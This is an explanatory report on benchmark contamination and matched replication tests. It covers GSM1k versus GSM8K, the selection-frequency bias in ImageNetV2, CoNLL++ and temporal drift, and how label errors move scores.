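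Most of the individual gaps are uncertain. For a model that scores around 50%, the gap has a standard error of about 2 points, and only one of the ten Mistral models had a gap more than twice its standard error. The agreement within the family is also weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because all the models answered the same problems.

Of the 63 models, 17 had a drop that was significant at the 5% level with the main prompt, and 12 did with the second. Chance would produce one or two with each prompt, so some of these drops are real. But only five models had a significant drop with both prompts: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Phi-1.5, Xwin-Math-13B and Cohere's Command.

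Part of the difference between prompts comes from grading. The program takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it can mark a correct solution wrong because of its format. DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, so we can learn little from its gap with the main prompt. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.4% on GSM1k in the paper but 95.2% on Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people extracted the final answers by hand. Zhang and colleagues also extracted answers by hand for some of the models and found no major change in their conclusions.

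### Comparing models that start level

The best evidence that the gaps reflect more than a difference in difficulty comes from models with similar GSM8K scores. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 76.0% on GSM8K and lost 0.9 points on GSM1k, while Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.2% and lost 6.2. Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 70B also scored within a point of each other on GSM8K, but Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points on GSM1k and Llama 3 70B lost 1.1. With the second prompt, Math-Shepherd lost 7.4 points and Llama 3 70B gained 3.4.

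If GSM1k were simply harder than GSM8K, both models in each pair should have dropped by about the same amount. Because they start from about the same score, measuring the drop in percentage points or log-odds makes little difference. Greater difficulty could explain the smaller drop in each pair, but not the other model's extra 5 or 6 points.

GSM1k could still be harder for one model than for another. A model trained on GSM8K's public practice problems, or on machine-written imitations of them, may handle GSM8K's phrasing better than slightly different phrasing, even if it never saw a test problem. A developer could also create a gap between the two scores by choosing the version of a model that does best on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues call all of this "overfitting" and conclude that contamination is probably not the full explanation.

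### Familiarity with the GSM8K text

To look for contamination more directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the GSM8K test problems. For a problem with c characters, the measure is the model's average log-probability per character:

familiarity = (1 ÷ c) × sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. The paper's abstract reports this as r² = 0.36, but its main text gives 0.36 as the rank correlation, with p = 0.03. If the main text is right, r² would be only about 0.13. Either way, most of the variation in the gaps is unexplained.

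The measure also has no baseline. A model trained on many school maths problems will assign fairly high probability to any such problem, even one it has never seen. Subtracting the same measure computed on the GSM1k problems would have removed much of this effect.

Several models don't fit the pattern. The base version of Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest familiarity of all and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but fairly low familiarity. Its developers used machine-generated data to train a second model that scores each step of a solution, then used those scores to train Math-Shepherd. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training passed on information about the correct reasoning without including the problems themselves.

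### Exposure without a gap

A model can also be trained on test problems without gaining from them. The Llemma models gave GSM8K a high probability but showed almost no gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Their developers, who published the training data, had found a very small number of GSM8K examples in it.

A strong model may gain little from contamination because it can already solve most of the problems. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of GSM1k, so it probably had room for only about 7 more points on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues think this is why Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, since the company is unlikely to have removed test problems from the training data for its largest model alone. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a guess about data that nobody outside the company has seen.

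Newer models can be heavily exposed to GSM8K. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which base models received a few solved examples and a question, and kept writing after answering it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems word for word with their reference answers, although none were in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 0.8%. GSM8K was equally old for both models, so its age can't explain the difference.

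ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, but its score falls to 17.2% if every problem it reproduced counts as wrong. The model might have solved many of those problems without having seen them, so the 74-point drop may overstate how much contamination inflated its score. Its score on a matched test like GSM1k would be a better estimate of its clean score, as long as that test had not leaked too.

### GSM1k after its release

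GSM1k is now public. Zhang and colleagues promised to release it once three open models built on different base models reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. When Scale AI retired its leaderboard in January 2025, five models had passed 95%, but only one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, was open. Scale AI has since posted the problems and their final answers on Hugging Face. The file history on the *gsm1k* page there goes back to about March 2025, though the files may not have been public at first.

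For models trained after that, equal scores on GSM8K and GSM1k could mean that neither score is inflated, or that both are. Zhang and colleagues had kept back a few problems in case the main set leaked when they sent it to companies' servers for testing, but they planned to release them with the rest. The best models already score 95–97% on GSM1k, so it also has little room left to show differences.

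### Matched tests for other benchmarks

Haimes and colleagues' matched test for TruthfulQA shows that a model with no gap on one benchmark can have a large gap on another. GPT-4 scored 1.2 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but 11.1 points lower on the matched questions than on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so remembering a specific answer may help more there than in arithmetic. The two studies also used different checks, and Haimes and colleagues' difficulty check was imprecise.

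They compared the gaps of three models with results from an earlier study, in which models had to fill in a hidden wrong answer from TruthfulQA:

| Model | Gap on TruthfulQA | Hidden answers reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.1 points | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 11.1 points | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 points | 15% |

The model that recalled the most had the smallest gap. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this is another reason not to treat recall as a measure of inflation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises readers of a public score to look for a matched comparison on the same model rather than rely on an audit of a different model.

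Some benchmark developers now set aside a matched test from the start. *Excess Separability* recommends holding back a random share of the items when a benchmark is first made. With a random split, developers don't have to match steps or answer sizes, because the two parts can differ only by chance. Developers can't do this once all of a benchmark's items are public, so older tests need new items written afterwards, which is more expensive.

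*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a test of long programming tasks, has a private set that its developers are saving for later comparisons with the public one. For *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, physicians working with AI made two private sets of 140 questions by the same procedure as the public test. Their small size allows monthly updates, but a score near 50% on 140 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap the size of most of those on GSM1k could easily go undetected. *GIM* also has public and private parts, which gave nearly equal results.

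For coding agents, MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are larger than any on GSM1k, even though DeepSWE is new. But the two models fell by similar amounts, as we would expect if the changes simply made the tasks harder. The rerun included no model known to be unexposed to DeepSWE, so it can't show how much of the drop came from difficulty.

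## When new images were harder than they looked: ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt two widely used tests for image classifiers, models that name the object in a picture. GSM1k later borrowed the study's design, but the 2019 study found much larger drops in accuracy, even though leaked test items were not the main suspected cause. CIFAR-10, from 2009, has tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The 2012 competition version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including 118 breeds of dog.

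Most classifiers of that period learned only from the training images published with each benchmark, so researchers could search those images for copies of test items. In CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that about 8% of the test images were near-duplicates. Models got almost all of these right. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-duplicates, its score on the other images, a, follows from:

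0.93 = 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × a

This gives a = 92.4%, so the near-duplicates inflated the score by 0.6 points. Models that had scored 93% lost 8 to 9 points on the new images.

### How the new tests came about

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new pictures from the same source, a collection of 80 million small images filed by search keyword. They matched the mix of keywords within each class, since a class can be less varied than its name suggests. The most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth bomber". For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, checked the labels using nearly the same instructions as for the original dataset. The new dataset is called ImageNetV2.

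Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows some of the scores.

| Test | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
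| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

By another common measure, which allows five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model lost about as much accuracy as the field had gained in five years.

### Adaptive overfitting

The usual explanation for such drops was adaptive overfitting, which happens when researchers choose between models by their scores on the same test set for years. Each choice favours models that happen to do well on those particular images. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a model, each of which would score 90% on an unlimited supply of images. On a 10,000-image test, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 90.8%. Other teams then build on that version, and these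 chance gains can accumulate even though no test image enters the training data.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how far a model's score on the old test exceeds its accuracy on the whole population of images that test was drawn from. The distribution gap is the difference between its accuracy on that population and its accuracy on the population the new test was drawn from. Sampling error comes from chance in which images were picked for the new test, and with 10,000 images it is at most about 1 point either way.

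One model's scores can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but comparing many models can help. Later models come after more rounds of selection, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their old scores more. They would then gain less on the new test than on the old one, and some would fall behind older models. In fact, the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, from 2012, came 64th of the ImageNet models on both tests, and the top model on the old test came third on the new one. The scores also lay close to a straight line:

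CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Both slopes are above one, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Strong adaptive overfitting would produce a slope below one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) confirmed the pattern on ImageNet with a larger collection of models, in which the old score predicted the new one almost perfectly. Researchers have since made the same comparison for systems that find names in news text.

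The slope is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. In percentage points, the best CIFAR-10 model in the table lost much less than the weakest. But its odds of a right answer fell by a factor of 2.9, compared with 2.2 for the weakest. A harder test can therefore produce a slope above one simply because strong models start close to 100%. The ranking and the size of the gains don't have this problem. The best CIFAR-10 model led the weakest by 12.8 points on the old images and by 22.4 on the new ones, so its lead was not just luck with the old test.

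Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive overfitting could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Another of their experiments is evidence against this for CIFAR-10. They retrained three models with the original test images mixed into the training data, and held out a fifth of the training images as a substitute test set. VGG scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images, about the same as its 93.6% on the original test set in this experiment. If years of selection had tuned models to the original test images, they should have scored lower on the held-out ones.

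Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why adaptive overfitting was so weak. Researchers may adopt only models that are clearly better, which limits how much chance gains on the test set can accumulate. Standard training methods may also produce models so similar that their test scores differ little by chance.

### Selection frequency

The other likely explanation was that the new images were harder, although Recht and colleagues had tried to prevent this on ImageNet. They showed each Mechanical Turk worker 48 images and a class name, and asked the worker to select the images containing an object of that class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. Images with a low selection frequency tend to be confusing or wrongly labelled, and models do worse on them.

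At least ten workers judged each new candidate image, and workers also judged a sample of the original images. For each class, the team sorted the original images into bands by selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that band.

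They also made two other versions of the test from the same candidates. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten images selected most often in each class.

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

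Accuracy differs by 14 points between the matched version and the version with the most often selected images, even though the team reviewed all three versions by hand to remove wrong labels. That gap is about as large as the range of accuracy among all the convolutional networks (the standard design for classifiers at the time) that came after AlexNet.

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. By this measure, the images in the matched version were slightly easier, so it is puzzling that models still lost almost 12 points on them.

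### Matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified the matching as a likely cause. Ten workers' choices give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select an image. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but choosing images by these estimates favours those with errors in one direction.

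They illustrate this with two piles of coins, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads all ten times, about one in 1,024. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but on the next ten flips the fair ones will land heads about half the time.

ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for quality, while the new pool of Flickr candidates still contained many poor ones. If eight of ten workers select a Flickr candidate, it may be a good image or a mediocre one that more workers than usual selected by chance. An original ImageNet image with the same eight votes is more likely to be good, because good images are more common in ImageNet.

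Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect in a simplified model. Let s be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. In the candidate pool, s follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has an average of α/(α+β). Among the original images, s follows Beta(α+1, β), which is shifted towards higher values. The two densities are related by:

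p_old(s) = ((α+β)/α) × s × p_pool(s)

Now n workers judge each image and k of them select it. To match the two sets, the researchers keep candidates in proportion to how much more common their vote count is among original images than in the pool. For these distributions, that ratio is:

P_old(k) ÷ P_pool(k) = ((α+β)/α) × (k+α)/(n+α+β)

The last fraction is the average true frequency of pool images with k votes. An image with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, and the ratio rises in a straight line with k, so replacing k with ns gives the image's average chance of being kept, up to a constant. Multiplying by the pool's density gives the distribution of true frequencies in the new test:

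p_new(s) = p_pool(s) × ((α+β)/α) × (ns+α)/(n+α+β)

Splitting the numerator into ns and α, and using the first equation for the part with ns, gives:

p_new(s) = n/(n+α+β) × p_old(s) + (α+β)/(n+α+β) × p_pool(s)

The new test therefore mixes the distribution the researchers wanted with the unfiltered pool. Using more workers reduces the pool's share, but no finite number removes it.

Take α = β = 2 and ten workers. The original images then have an average true frequency of 3/5, or 0.600, and the pool has an average of 0.500. The weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new test averages:

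(10 × 0.600 + 4 × 0.500) ÷ 14 = 0.571

The votes used for matching would still average 0.600, because the matching forces them to. The table shows how the error shrinks with more workers.

| Workers per image | Weight of the pool | True average of the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.556 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 9% | 0.591 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.596 |

### Remeasuring the images

If the model is right, fresh votes should show a difference that the original votes could not. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers to judge each of the new images and a sample of the originals, mixed together in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images were therefore 4.5 points behind, whereas they had been 2 points ahead in the votes Recht and colleagues collected.

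Both averages were well above the earlier 71% and 73%, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with good records. Since the workers couldn't tell which test set an image came from, these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

The original votes show the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the ten votes per image and held back the other five as a check. The new set averaged 0.71 on the votes used for matching, the same as the original images, but 0.69 on the held-back votes. Matching with five votes instead of ten also increased the models' drop from 12 to 14 points, as the mixture formula would predict.

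They then estimated how well models would do on new images with the same true frequencies as the originals. Reweighting the new images by their 40 votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but left some of the bias in place because the votes give only noisy estimates of the true frequencies. The jackknife, a standard correction that leaves out one worker at a time to see how the result depends on the number of workers, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Their preferred method, which models the true frequencies directly, reduced it from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5.

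By that estimate, the bias in selection frequency accounts for about 8 points, or roughly 70% of the drop. The share varies across the three statistical methods, but even with the simplest one, the bias accounts for half the drop. The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, no longer clearly above one. This weakens the evidence against adaptive overfitting but does not provide evidence for it.

The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some workers accept almost anything and others are strict, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. The original images have passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones have passed only the later round. Adaptive overfitting could contribute, but Engstrom and colleagues can't separate it from other differences between the images.

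### Whether the new images are harder for people

A lower selection frequency suggests the new images are harder for people as well as for models. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this with five trained people. Each labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new images in random order, choosing from all 1,000 classes. An answer counted as correct if it named any class reviewers had accepted for that image, because many images contain several objects. The table gives the results, with drops calculated before rounding.

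| | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

The clearest comparison is between FixRes and person D, who scored about the same on the original images. On the new images, the model's score fell 5.9 points and the person's fell 0.9. Each person's drop has a standard error of about 1 point, so people may find the new images slightly harder, but a drop as large as the model's is very unlikely for them.

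All five people co-wrote the study. Three of them had reviewed the test images and labels months earlier, which could have helped them on both sets. The other two, persons D and E, had not, and their results were similar.

The human results are compatible with the lower selection frequencies because the tasks differ. A Mechanical Turk worker looks through 48 pictures for a small payment and may skip a difficult one. The five labellers trained for about two months, could consult 100 examples of each class, and typically spent 26 seconds on an image, so they could identify difficult images that many crowd workers would not select.

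Taori and colleagues, three of whom had helped to build ImageNetV2, treat the drop as a real weakness in the models. People do equally well on both sets, so they argue that a good enough classifier should too, whether or not selection frequency explains why current ones don't. This is a fair reply about how reliable classifiers are, but it doesn't affect Engstrom and colleagues' point that the two sets differ in a way that lowers scores. That difference is what matters for deciding whether the old scores were inflated.

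A model's training data also affects how much accuracy it loses on the new images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports a drop of about 6 points for CLIP models, which learn from web images and their captions, compared with about 12 for most models trained on ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet may have adapted to features that its training images share with the original test images but not with the new ones.

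### Several correct labels, and wrong ones

Labels are another possible cause of the drop. The standard score accepts only one label per image, so a prediction of "desk" counts as wrong if the official label is "laptop", even when both are in the picture. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an estimate that 34.4% of the new images have several valid labels, compared with 30.0% of the originals. When they allowed each of 315 models as many guesses as an image had valid labels, the accuracy gap between the two sets shrank substantially.

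The extra images with several labels can explain only part of the drop. If such images are equally hard to get right in both sets, the additional 4.4% would lower a model's accuracy by at most 4.4 points, and only if the model got all of them wrong. The models Shankar and colleagues tested lost less accuracy than usual when any valid label counted. However, Anzaku and colleagues note that Shankar's team did not specify which version of ImageNetV2 its images came from, and models score much higher on two of the three versions.

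Wrong labels are common in both sets. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the original test images and found that about 12% of the old labels were incorrect. For ImageNetV2, they estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images have wrong labels, based on how often two strong models agree with each other but not with the official label. Because this is only a minimum, we can't tell which set has more errors. Wrong labels make some images look harder than they are. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) selected the ImageNetV2 images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Other models scored 23% on all of these images, but 45% on those whose labels had passed a check.

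### Consequences for other matched tests

The same bias can affect any study that matches an old test and a new one on estimated difficulty. In the simplified model, the new test's average misses its target by:

(α+β)/(n+α+β) × (average of the original − average of the pool)

The error is therefore largest when the measurements are noisy and the candidates differ a lot from the original items. If the candidates are harder than the original items, the new test will be harder than it looks, and scores on the original test will seem inflated when they aren't. If the candidates are easier, the new test will be too easy, which could hide real inflation. GSM1k could have a bias of this kind because it was matched partly on a rough count of solution steps, although writers produced its problems to order instead of selecting them from an existing pool.

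A study can detect the bias by choosing items with one set of difficulty measurements and checking the match with a separate set. Engstrom and colleagues also showed that a better starting pool helps. When they first removed candidates that fewer than two of four separate workers had selected, models scored about 3 points higher on the resulting test, although the average of the votes used for matching barely changed.

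Checking that two tests look alike is not enough to show that they are equally hard. Recht and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the original CIFAR-10 test images from the new ones, much as Haimes and colleagues did with questions for TruthfulQA. The best classifier was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though VGG scored 8 points lower on the new images.

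## Keeping the labelling rules fixed: names in news text

The people who labelled ImageNetV2 followed nearly the same instructions as the original labellers. Consistency is harder in named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and sorting them by type, because the labels depend on many small conventions. If annotators apply these conventions differently on a new test, models can score lower on it even if no test data has leaked. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, measured this difference in labelling by relabelling articles from the old test.

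They rebuilt CoNLL-2003, the best-known test for this task. Annotators in Antwerp marked people, places, organisations and miscellaneous names in Reuters stories from 1996, as Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder describe in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", a model should mark "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a place. The miscellaneous type covers events and adjectives such as "Italian".

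The usual score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's marked names that are right, with recall, the share of the text's names that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a text has 120 names and a model marks 100, of which 90 are right, its precision is 90%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 81.8. A marked name is right only if its type and boundaries exactly match the reference. A model that marks "World Cup" where the reference has "1993 World Cup" makes two errors, a false name and a missed one, so small differences in convention can lower its scores considerably.

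### A 2020 copy of a 1996 test

Almost all the old test articles date from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same three days in 2020, split them into words with the same program, and drew articles at random until the total length matched. The new test, CoNLL++, has 46,587 tokens and the old one has 46,435. (A corrected version of the 1996 test, from *CrossWeigh* (2019), is also called CoNLL++.)

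All the models learned the task from the same labelled articles, which date from August 1996. Most had also learned about words in general from much larger collections of unlabelled text, called pre-training text. None of the pre-training text came from the period of the new articles, so it could not have contained the new test.

To check that they were following the old conventions, Liu and Ritter mixed articles from the 1996 test with the new ones and labelled both. Their labels for the old articles scored an F1 of 95.46 against the originals. They almost certainly knew which articles were old, because they were the only two annotators, they report no attempt at blinding, and news from 1996 is easy to recognise. They may therefore have followed the old conventions more closely on the old articles than on the new ones.

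The remaining disagreement, about 4.5 points, is more than twice the average drop from GSM8K to GSM1k. A reader could easily mistake its effect for leakage, because a model that perfectly reproduced the original annotators' choices would score 100 on the old articles with the old labels but only about 95.5 with Liu and Ritter's labels.

Different conventions probably explain only a small part of this disagreement. On the articles both annotators labelled, the second annotator's labels scored 96.23 against the first's, so the two disagreed with each other almost as much as with the original annotators. *CrossWeigh* also reports mistakes in the original labels of 186 sentences, about 5% of the old test.

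### Which models lost accuracy

Liu and Ritter tested more than 20 models. The table shows some of the results, with changes as a percentage of the old score.

| Model | Pre-training text | 1996 articles | 2020 articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | Wikipedia to 2014 | 91.0 | 72.6 | −20.3% |
| Stanford NLP | None | 88.3 | 76.6 | −13.3% |
| SciBERT | Scientific papers to 2019 | 87.1 | 79.3 | −8.9% |
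| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF | Wikipedia to 2014 | 90.3 | 84.4 | −6.5% |
| Flair | Wikipedia to 2014, news to 2011 | 92.5 | 87.3 | −5.6% |
| BERT-Large | Books to 2015, Wikipedia to 2018 | 91.8 | 89.9 | −2.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Web text and news to 2019 | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6% |
| LUKE | Web text and news to 2019, Wikipedia to 2018 | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.1% |

Leakage doesn't explain this pattern well. The Stanford tagger wasn't pre-trained, so pre-training couldn't have exposed it to the old test, yet its score fell by almost 12 points on the new one. RoBERTa and LUKE were pre-trained on large amounts of web text, which might include copies of the old test, and they scored slightly higher on the new one. Labelling differences can't easily explain the spread between models either, because every model was scored against the same two sets of labels.

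However, cleaner labels may account for the small gains. *CoNLL#* (Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2024) corrected the labels in the 1996 test while keeping its original conventions. The scores of three recent taggers then rose by 2.3 to 2.7 points. LUKE reached 97.1 on the corrected labels, compared with 95.3 on Liu and Ritter's 2020 articles. If the 2020 labels are equally clean, LUKE did nearly 2 points worse on the newer articles.

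### Twenty years of choosing models on one test

Liu and Ritter also looked for adaptive overfitting by fitting a line to the models' scores, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They found a slope of 2.729. A slope above one is again evidence against strong adaptive overfitting.

The line fits much more loosely than the one for ImageNet, accounting for only about 54% of the variation in the new scores. Without the four models that fell most, the slope is about 1.8. The ranking also changed a lot, with Flair dropping seven places and one version of Google's T5 model rising 11. Later models were often pre-trained on more recent text too, so the slope doesn't measure improvements in model design alone.

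In a second check, Liu and Ritter pooled only the 1996 training, development and test articles and randomly divided them into new sets of the same sizes. Models tuned to the original test articles should do worse on the reshuffled test, but 15 of 17 models did better, by up to 3%.

The reshuffled test was probably easier for other reasons. The original training articles are from August and the test articles from December. Reshuffling removes that gap, so more of the test's names are likely to appear in training. Rueda and colleagues found that three taggers recognised 96–97% of names they had seen in training but only about 92% of the others. The original test also has more label errors than the training data. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) changed 9.4% of the test's labels, compared with 7.0% across the whole dataset. Liu and Ritter had the resources for only one reshuffle and acknowledge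 that it may have been an easy one. The check could therefore miss a point or two of overfitting, but that is probably not enough to explain the largest falls.

### The age of the pre-training text

Liu and Ritter attribute most of the falls to temporal drift, by which they mean the gap in time between a model's pre-training text and the test. News from 2020 mentions people and organisations that older text doesn't. *Mitigating Temporal-Drift* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2021) describes the same problem with tweets, whose topics change quickly.

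To test this, Liu and Ritter rebuilt three taggers with newer pre-training text. The original versions were pre-trained mostly on news from 2007 to 2011, and the new versions on news from 2016 to 2019. The labelled training data and both tests stayed the same.

| Model | Gap with older text | Gap with newer text | Change on 1996 test | Change on 2020 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 5.15 | 2.45 | −1.55 | +1.15 |
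| Pooled Flair | 4.33 | 3.25 | −0.17 | +0.91 |
| ELMo | 5.28 | 1.32 | −0.25 | +3.71 |

All three gaps shrank, so the age of the text probably matters. The two news collections may also differ in ways other than date, and more than half of the reduction in Flair's gap came from a lower score on the old test. For these models, newer text raised scores on the 2020 articles by about 1 to 4 points.

A similar experiment with RoBERTa is much less convincing. Liu and Ritter gave 13 copies of the model extra training, each on news from a different year between 2007 and 2019, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the year and the change in score from the old test to the new one. Without the 2019 copy, the correlation is only about 0.32. All 13 copies scored between 92.7 and 93.3 on the new test. The original RoBERTa's training data already included text from as late as 2019, so extra training on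 2007 news could hardly make it equivalent to a model trained only on older text.

Other comparisons show large differences that the age of the text can't explain. Four sizes of T5 were trained on the same web text, collected in April 2019, but the smallest lost 2.9% on the new test and the largest gained 0.7%. SciBERT lost 8.9% even though its training text, taken from scientific papers, was recent. BiLSTM-CRF and BiLSTM-CNN-CRF have similar designs and both use word representations from Wikipedia up to 2014, yet one lost 18 points and the other 6.

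The amount of labelled training data also matters. Flair lost 9.0% when trained on a tenth of the 1996 training articles and 5.6% when trained on all of them. Liu and Ritter name model design, size and training data as important factors alongside the age of the text. Their further conclusion that temporal drift is the main factor goes beyond this evidence.

### Tables and subject matter

The two tests also contain different kinds of text. Liu and Ritter found that 71 of the 231 old articles consist largely of tables, such as sports results and betting odds, and these contain about 46% of the old test's names. The average sentence has 12.7 tokens in the old test and 23.6 in the new one. Without the tables, the old average rises to 18.5.

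Liu and Ritter report that removing the tables did not affect the models' performance, but they don't give the scores. Rueda and colleagues' results support this for recent taggers, since all three scored within a point of each other on table-like reports and ordinary articles. Older taggers may have done better or worse on tables.

Subject matter could have a larger effect. One tagger in the study by Rueda and colleagues had an F1 of 95.2 on sports articles in the old test but 87.7 on economic ones, which are full of acronyms and obscure companies. Liu and Ritter matched the tests by length and publisher but not by subject. A larger share of economic news in the 2020 test would lower scores even if the language of news had not changed.

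### How far labels alone can move a score

Careful annotators can disagree about how to correct the same test. In "Japan began the defense of their Asian Cup title", Rueda and colleagues label "Japan" as a place, as the original guidelines require for national teams. Rücker and Akbik label such teams as organisations. They also compared labelling adjectives such as "Italian" as miscellaneous names with giving them the type of the thing they refer to. This choice changed the F1 of four retrained taggers by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

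Errors in the reference answers can have far larger effects. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined BIRD, a test in which AI agents turn questions into database queries. They corrected 48 of 100 sampled examples and reran 16 agents. One agent's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, another's fell from 56% to 52%, and some agents moved nine places in the ranking. They also reworded 19 of the questions and added data to some of the databases, so errors in the reference answers were not the only cause of these changes.

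Corrections don't always matter this much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that correcting the labels on a set of difficult ImageNet pictures raised one model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for some apparent errors and lost credit for some apparent successes.

Word sense disambiguation means choosing which dictionary sense of a word fits a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of labels by scoring the same predictions against three sets of labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.4% with the original labels, 91.8% with a 2022 revision and 95.6% after language experts had reviewed the most disputed items. From the original labels to the final set, the six language models gained between 6.5 and 10.2 points, while three older specialised systems gained 3 to 4.

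A language model could therefore score up to 10 points higher on a new test with clean labels than on an equally difficult old test with its original labels. This difference could hide a similar amount of score inflation on the old test.

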